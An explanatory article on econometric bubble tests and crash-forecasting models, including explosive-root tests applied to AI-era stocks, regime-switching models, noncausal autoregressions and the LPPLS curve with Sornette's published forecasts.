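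Sarkar and Wells object that the older tests assume shocks of constant size. If a share's daily moves triple in size, a few large gains can dominate the regression and look like accelerating growth. They therefore set their thresholds by simulating random walks whose volatility changes over time.

They also use separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. The PWY test uses one threshold for both, based on how the statistic behaves in a random walk. Sarkar and Wells argue that this makes sense at the start but not at the end, when the price has just grown explosively. With 1,000 observations, their alarm starts when the statistic rises above 0.69 and ends when the statistic falls back to 3.45. The alarm can therefore stop well before the statistic returns to 0.69.

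In simulations, their test detected the start of a bubble 64 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 96 percent for PWY. Both tests did worst when the bubble began halfway through the sample, after a long calm period.

The gap was much larger on real prices. Sarkar and Wells tested the Magnificent Seven and five companies that make chips or supply other AI technology. For 2022–2026, the PWY test flagged 11 of the 12, all except Tesla. Their own test flagged six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Palantir, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron. For 2018–2020, PWY flagged 10 of the 11 companies with enough data, while their test flagged only Tesla. They found no significant bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

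They consider Alphabet and TSMC the strongest cases among current bubbles. They date the start of TSMC's bubble to September 2025 and Alphabet's to October 2025, and both were still under way when their data ended in 2026. Micron's also began in October 2025, and the evidence for it is stronger by one measure, since Micron was the only company whose 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient over 2022–2026 lay entirely above one. The intervals for Alphabet and TSMC did not exclude an ordinary random walk, but a bubble that began in late 2025 would have had little effect on an estimate for the whole period.

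A test that flags nearly every stock in nearly every period does seem too sensitive. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the volatility correction, because the new test also has a higher threshold. The PWY threshold that Sarkar and Wells cite is only about 0.02 at 1,000 observations. They also didn't compare their method with PSY, the test that Basele and colleagues used, because their method allows only one bubble per stock.

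The test counts a bubble only if the statistic stays above the threshold for two months, so a trader could not have confirmed an October start before December. The test can also date the end of a bubble when there has been no crash. In their main results, Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 (elsewhere in the paper, from January to August 2024). Yet by November 2024 Nvidia's shares had reached $147, about eight times their price in January 2023.

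### Growth that investors can see coming

Chen and colleagues object that a new technology can make prices grow explosively without any speculation, because investors pay in advance for the profits they expect from it.

Suppose investors learn that a technology will raise dividends by 20 percent in ten years. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, each year's wait multiplies the value of that gain by about 0.97. The news therefore raises the share price at once by about 15.2 percent (in logarithms). The technology's contribution to the price then grows by a factor of 1/0.97, or 1.031, each year. It reaches 15.7 percent after one year, 16.2 percent after two, and 20 percent just before the dividends rise.

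The price therefore has an explosive root even though there is no bubble. In the same model, a true bubble also grows by a factor of 1.031 on average, so the growth rate doesn't distinguish the two. When the dividends rise, the price-dividend ratio drops by 20 percent, which looks like a crash on a chart of the ratio even though the price hasn't fallen.

Chen and colleagues simulated markets without bubbles, in which a technology gradually speeds up dividend growth and then fades. The PSY test should have raised a false alarm in only 5 percent of the samples. It raised one in 93 percent when they used log prices with the trend removed, and in 100 percent when they used the price-dividend ratio. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. In another version of the price-dividend simulation, the false alarm rate was 10.4 percent, still twice what it should be, or 29.0 percent if investors learned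 about the technology as they went along.

To address this problem, they estimate how much of the Nasdaq's level technology can explain. They regress the log index on productivity, investment in information technology (IT), and patents granted, using a training period that they assume was free of bubbles. They then use the fitted equation to predict the index in later years and run the PSY test on the gap between the actual and predicted values.

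For the dot-com boom, with 1975–1990 as the training period, the adjustment removed the May 1996 signal but left an explosive gap from December 1999 to March 2000. This supports a middle view, in which technology justified much of the rise but not the final months. But the evidence is weak, because the result was significant only at the 10 percent level and disappeared when the training period ended in 1988 or 1992, or when the test used older values of the technology measures.

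For the AI rally of 2020–2025, the test used the equation trained on 2006–2019 data and found no explosive gap between the Nasdaq and the level predicted from the technology measures. The test statistic was −0.275, below the 10 percent critical value of 1.810, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent below the predicted level. The result held for all 121 training periods tried, although a version with nine explanatory variables did reject the hypothesis of no explosive gap at the 10 percent level.

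The ordinary PSY test, on data from 1975 to 2025, also detected no Nasdaq bubble in 2020–2025, so the adjustment doesn't explain that result. Basele and colleagues and Chen and colleagues applied the same basic test to the same index but disagreed about whether there was a bubble.

The adjustment matters more for individual companies. The ordinary test flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for each company's revenue and research spending, the test flagged only Tesla and Apple.

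| Test of the AI boom | Nasdaq index | Individual stocks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubble | Six of the Magnificent Seven, all but Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | No bubble | Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Broadcom, Palantir |
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary PSY test | No bubble in 2020–2025 | Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla, Nvidia |
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology | No bubble in 2020–2025 | Tesla, Apple |

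Sarkar and Wells tested the most companies, but no stock appears in every row, not even one of the Magnificent Seven. The data also end at different times: January 2025 for Basele and colleagues, December 2025 for Chen and colleagues' index tests, and 2026 for Sarkar and Wells.

### Why a negative result doesn't rule out speculation

Chen and colleagues caution that a negative result "does not rule out a bubble that has been absorbed into the proxies", the technology measures used to predict the price. A boom in share prices makes it easier for companies to raise money, which they may spend on data centres and research. That spending raises the technology measures and therefore the predicted price, so the gap between the predicted and actual price shrinks. A positive result is more robust, because this feedback makes a bubble harder to detect.

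The effect could be large. In the equation for the AI era, a 1 percent increase in IT investment raises the predicted Nasdaq by about 2.1 percent. If a bubble led companies to invest 10 percent more, the predicted index would rise by about 23 percent, and the test would treat that much overpricing as justified. However, Chen and colleagues found that share returns did not help to predict the technology measures during either boom. This is some evidence against the effect, but it doesn't rule out a slower one.

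The coefficients also shift over time. In the equation for 1975–1990, a 1 percent increase in IT investment raised the predicted index by only 0.46 percent, less than a quarter of the later figure. A formal test rejected constant coefficients in both training periods. The predicted Nasdaq for 2020–2025 depends on the assumption that the relationship from 2006–2019 still held, and Yukalov criticises autoregressions for this kind of assumption.

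I would not read the negative result as clearing AI stocks in general.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, see the most bubble-like signs in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Many of these have no daily share price, so none of the tests can cover them. Wang and Chen also stress that explosive prices don't prove that investors are irrational.

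### Choose the window, the volatility correction and the measure of value

Much of the disagreement comes from choices that the user has to make before running a test. One is the minimum window. A short window can isolate a brief bubble, but it adds more regressions and so raises the bar for all of them. Phillips and colleagues give these 5 percent critical values for large samples:

| Minimum window, as a share of the sample | PWY | PSY |
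|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.18 | 1.56 |
| 20 percent | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| 10 percent | 1.49 | 2.14 |

The window must also be shorter than the time between two bubbles, or the test can't separate them. A common rule sets it at $0.01 + 1.8/\sqrt{T}$ of the sample, where $T$ is the number of observations. For the Nasdaq data from 1975 to 2025, this gives 50 months. Any window of at least 50 months that ends in December 2025 starts in November 2021 or earlier, so it includes the whole fall in technology shares during 2022. As in the example of the repeating bubble, a fall inside the window pulls the estimated coefficient down. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found no AI bubble in the index even before their adjustment. Someone testing a three-year-old boom needs a shorter window or more frequent data, and should choose it before seeing the result.

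The volatility correction seems to matter more for single stocks than for an index. It moved the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble by only two months, but with it Sarkar and Wells flagged about half as many companies as the PWY test did in 2022–2026. Someone monitoring individual shares with daily data should use a test that allows for changing volatility. It is also worth checking whether that test's alarm persists after a modest change in the threshold.

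What an alarm means depends on the measure of value used in the test. A test on the price alone can respond to a boom in dividends. Dividing the price by dividends, or by rents for housing, removes that problem, but the test can still respond to growth that investors expect and haven't yet received. Subtracting an estimate of the part explained by technology removes some of that expected growth but may also remove part of the bubble. Chen and colleagues recommend running the test both with and without this adjustment. If both versions give an alarm, the price has grown explosively beyond what measured technology explains. If only the unadjusted version does, the user still can't tell whether investors are paying for real growth or the boom has inflated the technology measures.

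## Estimate crash odds with switching regimes or reversed time

A test for explosive growth can show that a price is rising unusually fast, but estimating the probability of a crash next month requires a model that can produce crashes. In one such model, the market switches at random between a calm regime and a turbulent one, each with its own linear equation. Another is an autoregression that runs backwards in time, so that today's price depends on future shocks.

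### A market with two regimes

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a way to estimate an autoregression whose parameters depend on a regime that nobody observes directly. A simple version is

$$y_t = c_{s_t} + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \sigma_{s_t} z_t$$

where $s_t$ is the regime in period $t$ and $z_t$ is a normal shock with a standard deviation of 1. The constant $c$ and the size of the shocks $\sigma$ change with the regime. The regime itself follows a Markov chain, which means that the odds of the next regime depend only on the current one. A transition matrix lists these odds, for example:

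$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first row, a calm month has a 98 percent chance of being followed by another calm month and a 2 percent chance of being followed by a turbulent one. In the second row, a turbulent month has a 15 percent chance of being followed by a calm one. Calm spells therefore last 50 months on average, and turbulent spells last almost seven.

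Because the regime is hidden, the analyst estimates its probability from the returns. Let $\pi_{t-1}$ be the probability that last month was turbulent. The matrix gives the probability for this month before the return is known, and Bayes' rule then updates it:

$$\tilde\pi_t = 0.85\,\pi_{t-1} + 0.02\,(1-\pi_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t = \frac{\tilde\pi_t f_T(y_t)}{\tilde\pi_t f_T(y_t) + (1-\tilde\pi_t) f_C(y_t)}$$

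Here $f_T(y_t)$ and $f_C(y_t)$ measure how likely the month's return is in the turbulent and the calm regime.

Suppose that calm months have an average return of 0.8 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent, that turbulent months have an average of −2 percent and a standard deviation of 8 percent, and that $\phi$ is zero. If last month had a 5 percent chance of being turbulent, this month has a 6 percent chance. If the market then falls by 6 percent, the probability of turbulence rises to 22 percent, because that return is about 4.3 times as likely in the turbulent regime.

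| Latest returns | Probability that the latest month was turbulent | Mean forecast for next month | Chance of a fall of more than 15 percent next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | +0.6% | 0.3% |
| One fall of 6 percent | 22% | +0.2% | 1.1% |
| Two falls of 6 percent | 52% | −0.5% | 2.4% |
| A long run of 2 percent gains | 1% | +0.7% | 0.15% |

The odds of a crash now vary from month to month, and the mean forecast can turn negative. But the odds rise only after the market has started to fall. The last row is worse because a bubble's steady gains make the market look safer, however high the price has climbed.

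A threshold autoregression, which the statistician Howell Tong developed in the late 1970s, switches between equations based on an observed value instead of a hidden regime. Suppose overpricing grows 3 percent a month while it is below 40 percent of fundamental value and shrinks 30 percent a month once it is above. Overpricing that starts at 30 percent would pass 40 percent in month ten and drop to 28 percent in month eleven. A plain autoregression can't forecast a turning point that depends on how high the price is. But an analyst can estimate the threshold only if overpricing has crossed it before.

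### Let the odds depend on the size of the bubble

Van Norden and Schaller (1994), in *Speculative Behaviour, Regime-Switching, and Stock Market Crashes*, based a switching model on historical accounts of manias and panics. It has a regime in which the bubble survives and another in which it at least partly collapses. The chance of a collapse rises with the size of the bubble:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{return if the bubble survives} &= \beta_{S0} + \beta_{Sb} B_t + u^S_{t+1} \\ \text{return if it collapses} &= \beta_{C0} + \beta_{Cb} B_t + u^C_{t+1} \\ \text{probability of survival} &= \Phi(\beta_{q0} + \beta_{qb}|B_t|) \end{aligned}$$

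$B_t$ is the gap between the price and the fundamental value, as a share of the price. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. If the theory is right, $\beta_{qb}$ and $\beta_{Cb}$ are both negative, meaning that a bigger bubble is more likely to collapse and the price falls further when it does. The gap can also be negative, and a "collapse" then means that the price rises.

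Brooks and Katsaris (2005), in *Trading rules from forecasting the collapse of speculative bubbles*, added trading volume to the model, on the theory that volume rises as more investors expect a crash soon and sell. They measured how far last month's volume was above or below its six-month average. They estimated the model on monthly data for the S&P 500 and its predecessors from 1888 to 2003.

With no bubble and normal volume, they put the chance of entering the collapsing regime next month at 2.6 percent. In September 1929, they estimated the bubble at 39 percent of the price, and volume was 18 percent above average. With those values, their coefficients give a 9 percent chance of collapse, with an expected return of −4.8 percent in that regime and +0.95 percent otherwise. The mean forecast across both regimes was therefore still a gain of about 0.4 percent. The chance of losing more than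 20 percent in a month was about 0.7 percent, five times as high as with no bubble. They estimated the coefficients from the whole sample, so these odds rely on data from after September 1929.

Brooks and Katsaris also ran a real-time test. They started with data up to 1945, forecast the next month, added that month's data and re-estimated the model, repeating these steps until January 2003. In August 1987, the estimated chance of an extreme loss the following month (a return at least two standard deviations below average) was 3.4 percent, compared with an average of 2.4 percent over the previous year. The estimate rose two months before the crash, but few investors would sell because a risk had gone from 1 in 42 to 1 in 29. The version without volume gave almost the same figures.

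Their trading rule sold shares when the chance of a crash rose into the top tenth of its past values, and normally bought them back when that chance fell below its median. It also bought when the chance of a rally was high.

| Strategy | Value in January 2003 of $1 invested in the late 1940s, after inflation |
|---|---|
| Hold shares throughout | $38.36 |
| Rule with volume (Brooks and Katsaris) | $24.79 |
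| Rule without volume (van Norden and Schaller's model) | $9.70 |

The volume rule had some skill. Its average return beat those of 99.99 percent of random rules that held shares equally often, and its return per unit of risk was higher than that of simply holding shares. A restricted model in which the two regimes had different volatility but the same average return did worse, which suggests that the rule did more than avoid volatile months.

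But the rule kept investors out of the market 62 percent of the time. It was ahead of simply holding shares until December 1992, then missed much of the 1990s boom because the estimated bubble kept growing. An investor who followed it ended up with about a third less money than one who simply held shares. The warnings may still have been reasonable, as Brooks and Katsaris suggest, even though no full collapse came before their data ended.

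The model also has trouble predicting the direction of large moves. A large bubble makes the collapsing regime more likely, and returns in that regime have a standard deviation of 10.5 percent a month, compared with 3.2 percent otherwise. The estimated chance of a large gain therefore often rises along with the chance of a crash, much as it does in a GARCH model.

### Regimes that the data don't contain

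An analyst cannot estimate a regime that never occurred in the sample. Crashes are so rare that 20 years of monthly returns often contain none, and the best-fitting probability of entering a crash regime is then zero. The analyst can add older data, as Brooks and Katsaris did by starting in 1888, but then has to assume that the next crash will resemble those of 1929 or 1907.

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Bubbles and Flash Crashes* (Banerjee, Chevillon and Kratz, 2018) criticises models in which the autoregressive coefficient moves above one and back on fixed dates, as in the theory behind the PWY and PSY tests. Such dates can describe a past bubble, but the models give no way to predict them. The paper instead proposes a model that draws a new coefficient at random every period. A bubble is then a chance run of coefficients above one, and the model needs no separate crash regime.

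Suppose the logarithm of the coefficient is normal with a mean of 0.5 percent a month and a standard deviation of 4 percent, and other shocks are negligible. Over a year, the price has a 12 percent chance of rising by more than 25 percent and a 2 percent chance of falling by more than 20 percent. An analyst can estimate these odds from ordinary months, without having seen a crash. But the monthly draws are independent, so a long boom doesn't change the odds of a fall.

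More flexible equations don't reliably forecast better, either. In a 1999 study, James Stock and Mark Watson compared 49 methods, including neural networks and autoregressions that move smoothly between two regimes, on 215 monthly American economic series. The best single method was a linear autoregression with a preliminary test for a unit root, although averaging forecasts from several methods improved on it. In 2005, Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros found that smooth-transition models generally beat linear ones on 47 series from the G7 countries when they chose the specification carefully and updated it over time. Neither study was about crashes, and average accuracy over all months is a poor guide to accuracy in the few months around a crash.

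### An autoregression that runs backwards

An ordinary AR(1) builds today's value from yesterday's value and a new shock. A noncausal AR(1) uses tomorrow's value instead:

$$X_t = \rho X_{t+1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

$$X_t = \varepsilon_t + \rho\,\varepsilon_{t+1} + \rho^2 \varepsilon_{t+2} + \dots$$

Today's value is therefore a weighted sum of present and future shocks. The shocks are a mathematical device for describing the shape of the series, so the model doesn't require knowledge of the future. One interpretation is that prices rise in anticipation of an event that then ends the boom.

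Take $\rho = 0.9$ and a single shock of 100 in month 20, with all other shocks zero:

| Month | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 34.9 | 59.0 | 81 | 90 | 100 | 0 |

This series is an ordinary autoregression when read from right to left, with a shock that arrives and then fades by a tenth each month. From left to right, the value grows by 11 percent a month, so each monthly gain is larger than the last, and then it collapses. Small shocks in the other months would make the path look more like a real price, and another very large shock would produce another bubble.

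So linear autoregressions can generate booms and crashes, despite the claim that they can't. This equation is linear with one constant coefficient, and the series is stationary, yet bubbles form and burst repeatedly. Yukalov's criticism does apply to the usual way of fitting such equations. Least squares relies on correlations, which are the same in both directions of time. An analyst who fits an ordinary AR(1) to this kind of data will find a coefficient near 0.9 and forecast a 10 percent decline at every stage of a bubble, when the series will actually either rise 11 percent or collapse.

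An analyst can identify the direction of time only if the errors aren't normally distributed. Hecq and Voisin (2019), in *Forecasting bubbles with mixed causal-noncausal autoregressive models*, use least squares to choose the total number of terms. They then compare how well each split of these terms into lags (past values) and leads (future values) fits the data. A mixed model with one lag and one lead can produce a steep rise followed by a fast but not instant decline.

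### Crash odds from a single shock

Heavy tails also let us calculate the odds of a crash. *The Causal-Noncausal Tail Processes* (Gourieroux, Lu and Robert, 2025) uses the "single big jump" principle that when a sum of heavy-tailed shocks is extremely large, one shock almost always accounts for nearly all of it. If the price is far above normal, there is probably one enormous shock ahead, and the bubble will burst just after it arrives, but nobody knows when that will be.

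Let the probability of a shock larger than $x$ be proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large. The number $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower value means more extreme shocks. A shock $k$ periods away contributes only $\rho^k$ of its size to today's price, so it has to be $x/\rho^k$ to explain a price of $x$. The probability of a shock that large is proportional to $\rho^{\alpha k}$. For the probabilities of all possible distances to add up to one, the chance that the shock is exactly $k$ periods away must be $(1-\rho^\alpha)\rho^{\alpha k}$. The bubble survives $h$ more periods if the shock is at least that far away:

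$$P(\text{survive } h \text{ periods}) = \sum_{k=h}^{\infty} (1-\rho^\alpha)\rho^{\alpha k} = \rho^{\alpha h}$$

*Conditional Moments of Noncausal Alpha-Stable Processes* (Fries, 2018) obtains this result for stable distributions, a heavy-tailed family with $\alpha$ below 2. Gourieroux and colleagues work with a much wider class of errors with the same kind of tail.

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, a bubble that is already far advanced survives each period with probability $0.9^{1.5}$, or 0.854. The crash hazard is therefore 14.6 percent a period. Other values of $\alpha$ give quite different odds for the same growth rate:

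| Tail index $\alpha$ | Chance of surviving 1 period | Chance of surviving 12 periods | Mean forecast change over 1 period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 53% | +5.4% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 28% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 85.4% | 15% | −5.1% |

When shocks are less extreme, the price is less likely to reach a much higher peak. The current price is therefore probably closer to the top, which makes a crash more likely.

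The last column shows a problem with using the model for share prices. Investors normally expect to be paid for taking a risk, but when $\alpha$ is above 1 they lose money on average by holding the bubble. The Blanchard and Watson example, in which investors earn their required return, corresponds to $\rho = 0.945$ and $\alpha = 0.91$.

The formula is exact only in the limit, as the price becomes extremely high, so its crash odds are reliable for a very large bubble but misleading for a moderate one. Fries checked a version with three leads on 100 million simulated observations. The theoretical chance of a crash within five periods was 78.2 percent. The actual frequency was 76.9 percent in the top 1 percent of observations, but only 58.2 percent in the top 20 percent.

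### Why constant odds don't give a date

In the survival formula, a bubble's chance of bursting in the next period doesn't depend on its age or size. With a hazard of 14.6 percent, half of these bubbles burst within about four and a half periods and 5 percent last 19 periods, but even those have a 14.6 percent chance of bursting in the next one. The next period is therefore always the most likely time for the crash, though predicting a crash then will be wrong 85 percent of the time.

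Fries compares this to radioactive decay, in which physicists know the half-life of a substance but can't predict when a particular atom will decay. If the model is right, even a better method couldn't forecast the crash date from past prices. The model also avoids the problem of a publicly known crash date, which traders would act on in advance.

It is doubtful that real bubbles behave like this. Hecq and Voisin expect a crash in share prices to become more likely as prices get higher, as it does in van Norden and Schaller's model. Fries points out that past prices can matter more in more complex noncausal models.

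Knowing the odds of a crash doesn't make it obvious what an investor should do. Fries worked out the best strategies for several imaginary investors who faced a bubble growing by about 43 percent a year with a half-life of almost 14 months. At the highest starting price, an investor who cared especially about avoiding extreme outcomes had two almost equally good choices: put 36 percent of the portfolio into the bubble for 15 months, or bet 62 percent against it for 11 months.

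### The nickel bubble of 2007

Many heavy-tailed distributions have no exact formula for the whole range of forecasts, especially at moderate prices. Hecq and Voisin compared two ways to approximate that range.

The simulation method draws many sequences of future shocks, gives more weight to those that fit today's price, and calculates how often the price falls next. When the price is very high, the method needs a huge number of sequences, because few contain a shock big enough to explain the price. With too few sequences, two runs could give opposite answers.

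The sample method replaces the simulated futures with past values of the series, so its results depend on the series' history. In one experiment, two simulated series ended at the same high value, where the true chance of a fall of at least 25 percent was 20.5 percent. The sample method estimated 55.7 percent for the series that had never been so high before and 26.3 percent for the one that had already had a larger bubble.

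Hecq and Voisin then applied both methods to monthly nickel prices from 1980 to 2017, after removing the long-run trend. Their preferred model had one lag with a coefficient of 0.60, one lead with a coefficient of 0.74, and errors from a t-distribution with 1.32 degrees of freedom. The largest bubble collapsed in June 2007.

| Stage of the nickel bubble | Share of values below this price, according to the model | Chance of a fall next month, simulation method | Chance of a fall next month, sample method |
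|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.8% | 14.7% | 29.1% |
| Early rise | 90.2% | 27.3% | 48.4% |
| Above all earlier values | 97.5% | 32.5% | 58.7% |
| Close to the peak | 98.4% | 33.0% | 59.1% |
| Peak | 98.8% | 34.2% | 60.4% |
| After the crash | 92.3% | 28.9% | 36.2% |

The crash odds rose early in the boom, which is useful, but hardly changed once the price had passed its earlier record. At the peak, the simulation method put the chance of a fall at about one in three, close to the survival formula's 33 percent for these coefficients. Someone who sold whenever the odds reached that level would have sold before the peak.

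The sample method gave higher odds throughout, mainly because the price was reaching unprecedented levels. After the crash, the data included a larger bubble, so the method estimated a lower risk than it had at a similar price on the way up, but the price collapsed again the next month.

Hecq and Voisin estimated the coefficients from the full sample, including the crash and the ten years after it, so this wasn't a real-time test. The trend they removed also depended on later prices, and they acknowledge that removing it may have altered the behaviour of the series. The results show how the odds move during a bubble, but a forecaster in early 2007 would have had different estimates.

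### Odds for shares, carbon and green energy

Fries also estimated crash odds for American share indexes in September 2019. Fries took the growth rate from an exponential curve fitted to prices since December 2008. There was no good way to estimate the tail index from a bubble that hadn't burst, so Fries used a range from 0.5 to 2. The estimated chance of a crash within a year was 7 to 25 percent for the Nasdaq and 5 to 21 percent for the S&P 500.

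The S&P 500 fell by a third in early 2020, but a crash in the model means a return to pre-bubble levels, and the index stayed far above its 2008 level. The calculation also assumes that the whole rise was a bubble. A savings account paying 1.2 percent a month would get the same crash odds as the Nasdaq, because the formula uses only the growth rate and the assumed tail index.

Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, applied the method to the price of European Union carbon dioxide permits. The price had risen from about €10 a tonne in March 2018 to €25 by the end of the year, after a reform that would reduce the supply. Using data up to October 2018, they estimated a 39 to 86 percent chance of a collapse within a year. The price soon levelled off, but it was still €25 at the beginning of 2020.

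Friedrich and colleagues suggest that either traders had settled on a reasonable price or a collapse was overdue. The model doesn't allow the first possibility, since a large bubble in it can only keep growing or burst. One price that didn't collapse isn't enough to reject a 39 percent chance of collapse, but it makes an 86 percent chance less plausible.

A more recent application uses this choice between growth and collapse to detect bubbles. Giancaterini, Hecq and colleagues (2025), in *Bubble Detection with Application to Green Bubbles*, start from a mixed model with a lag coefficient $\phi$ and a lead coefficient $\psi$. At a very high price, the ratio $g$ of the next value to the current one should be close to either $1/\psi$, if the bubble grows, or $\phi$, if it is bursting. They therefore calculate

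$$\xi = (g - \phi)(1 - \psi g)$$

which is zero in both cases. With $\phi = 0.3$ and $\psi = 0.9$, the values in one of their simulations, a rise of 11 percent or a fall of 70 percent gives zero, while an unchanged price gives 0.07. A series of values near zero while the price is high suggests a bubble.

Giancaterini and colleagues study the Renixx, an index of 30 renewable energy companies, over 266 months from January 2002 to February 2024, and two clean energy funds over 182 months from January 2009. The index had large booms and falls around 2008 and 2020, and the fund records cover only the later one. This is very few bubbles to judge the method on, and they note that it can't distinguish a bubble from a brief spike. They also remove the trend with a flexible curve whose segments each cover two years. During a boom, forecasters don't yet have the later prices that help separate the trend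 from the bubble.

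## Fit a price curve that contains its own turning point

One way to estimate when a boom will end is to fit past prices with a curve that gets steeper until a particular day, and to treat that day as the likely end. This gives a date, while a switching model gives only the odds of a crash next month and a noncausal autoregression gives only the odds that a bubble survives. The best-known curve of this kind is the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, which Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette developed around 1999. The method that Yukalov recommends in place of autoregressions also produces a curve that can turn.

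In *Why Stock Markets Crash*, Sornette is less dismissive of autoregressions than Yukalov. He calls forecasts of trend reversals very unreliable, especially in linear autoregressive models, but doesn't call them impossible. The practical question is whether either curve forecasts reversals more reliably.

### From imitation to a rising crash hazard

In the LPPLS model, many traders decide partly by copying the people around them. When imitation is weak, their opinions differ, and their purchases and sales roughly cancel out. As imitation gets stronger, larger groups come to share an opinion, and a small disturbance can make many people sell at once. The crash hazard therefore rises as the boom goes on.

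Sornette compares the market at this stage to a ruler balanced upright on a fingertip. A draught may tip it over, but it falls because its position is unstable. This would explain why nobody has found a convincing trigger for the crash of October 1987. Markets in 19 of 23 industrial countries fell by more than 20 percent that month, including some without the computer trading that many people blamed in the United States.

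The link from hazard to price comes from Blanchard and Watson's bubble, in which investors hold an overpriced asset only if its gains make up for the risk. Suppose a crash would wipe out a fraction $\kappa$ of the price, and its hazard at time $t$ is $h(t)$. Leaving aside the normal return that investors require, the price must grow at the rate

$$\frac{d \ln p}{dt} = \kappa\, h(t)$$

If a crash would cut the price by 20 percent and the hazard is 1 percent a month, the price has to rise by 0.2 percent a month. If the hazard rises to 10 percent, it has to rise by 2 percent a month. So a rising hazard makes the price accelerate.

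The model assumes that the hazard is proportional to $(t_c - t)^{\beta - 1}$, where $t_c$ is the "critical time" and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the hazard doubles each time the remaining period shrinks to a quarter, for example from 100 days to 25. Adding up the growth gives a curve for the logarithm of the price:

$$\ln p(t) = A + B\,(t_c - t)^{\beta}, \qquad B < 0$$

The growth is faster than exponential because the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Lin and Sornette (2009) use this to define a bubble in *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times*. They argue that someone can always attribute exponential growth to some fundamental cause. Expected technology profits create this difficulty for the tests of explosive growth. Growth that keeps accelerating towards a fixed date is much harder to justify that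 way.

The crash is most likely around the critical time, but it can come earlier or not at all. Suppose a crash would cut the price by 20 percent, and the logarithm of the price has another 0.10 to rise before the critical time. Since the growth rate is 0.2 times the hazard, the hazard over that period adds up to 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. The chance of reaching the critical time without a crash is then $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent, so even someone who knew the curve exactly could not treat its end as the date of a crash.

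Lin and Sornette also let the critical time itself vary. In the simplest version of their model, the growth rate is proportional to the price. A price that starts at 100 and initially grows at 5 percent a month follows $p = 2000/(20 - t)$, where $t$ is in months. It reaches 200 in month 10, doubles again by month 15, and would become infinite in month 20, the critical time. If the price in month 10 is actually 190, the implied critical time moves to 10 + 2000/190, or about month 20.5.

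Lin and Sornette assume that this implied date fluctuates around a fixed average and that each deviation fades over time. In discrete time, the date then follows a stationary AR(1) process. Their bubble test relies on this, because the right nonlinear transformation turns an accelerating price into a series that a linear model can describe.

The hazard of a crash can rise without volatility rising. Sornette, Cauwels and Smilyanov (2018) examined forty past bubbles in *Can We Use Volatility to Diagnose Financial Bubbles?* and found that volatility usually barely changed before the crash and often fell. Malaysian and Philippine shares both boomed in 1993 and crashed in January 1994, but volatility fell before the crash in Malaysia and rose in the Philippines. A GARCH model tracks volatility, so it can't be relied on to detect a bubble.

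### Fit seven parameters to one boom

The full LPPLS formula adds oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches:

$$\ln p(t) = A + B\,(t_c - t)^{\beta}\left[1 + C\cos\left(\omega \ln(t_c - t) + \phi\right)\right]$$

Sornette's group explains the oscillations as bursts of fear of a crash that interrupt the rise. The time left until $t_c$ shrinks by the same factor, $e^{2\pi/\omega}$, from each oscillation to the next. With $\omega = 6$ the factor is 2.85, so if one peak comes 285 days before $t_c$, the next three come 100, 35 and 12 days before it.

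Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, uses these limits for the parameters, based on Sornette's book:

| Parameter | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| $t_c$ | Critical time | From the end of the data to one full sample length later |
| $A$ | Log price at the critical time | Any |
| $B$ | Size of the accelerating rise, negative for a bubble | −10 to 10 |
| $\beta$ | How the rise accelerates, with lower values putting more of it near the end | 0.1 to 0.9 |
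| $C$ | Size of the oscillations | −1 to 1 |
| $\omega$ | Frequency of the oscillations | 5 to 15 |
| $\phi$ | Position of the oscillations in time | −π to π |

An analyst fits the curve by least squares, as with an autoregression, but the calculation is harder:

1. Choose trial values for $t_c$, $\beta$, $\omega$ and $\phi$.
2. Find the best $A$, $B$ and $C$ for those values with an ordinary linear regression.
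3. Adjust the four trial values to reduce the squared errors, and repeat until they stop falling.
4. Start again from other trial values, because the search can get stuck on a poor solution.

In 2013, Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette made the search easier by replacing the cosine and its $\phi$ with the sum of a sine and a cosine. This left three parameters for the search and four for the regression.

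Users also fit the curve to many stretches of data that end on the same day, such as the 125 that Song and colleagues used for the 2020 crash. If most of the fits give a critical time within the same few weeks, that is more reassuring than a date from a single fit. But the stretches overlap heavily, so 125 similar answers provide much less evidence than 125 independent ones would.

### Warnings published before the outcome

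The most useful evidence comes from forecasts that Sornette's group at ETH Zurich published in advance. In July 2009 they gave a 60 percent chance that a boom in Shanghai shares would end between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August, about a week after that window, and then lost more than 20 percent by the end of the month. The forecast would have been very useful to an investor even though it missed the date.

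That November, the group started the Financial Bubble Experiment to answer the objection that forecasters publicise only their successes. They first published a digital fingerprint of their forecasts, a code calculated from the text, and released the forecasts about six months later. Anyone could then check that the text hadn't changed. The first round covered four assets. The second identified seven bubbles but gave likely end dates for only four of them.

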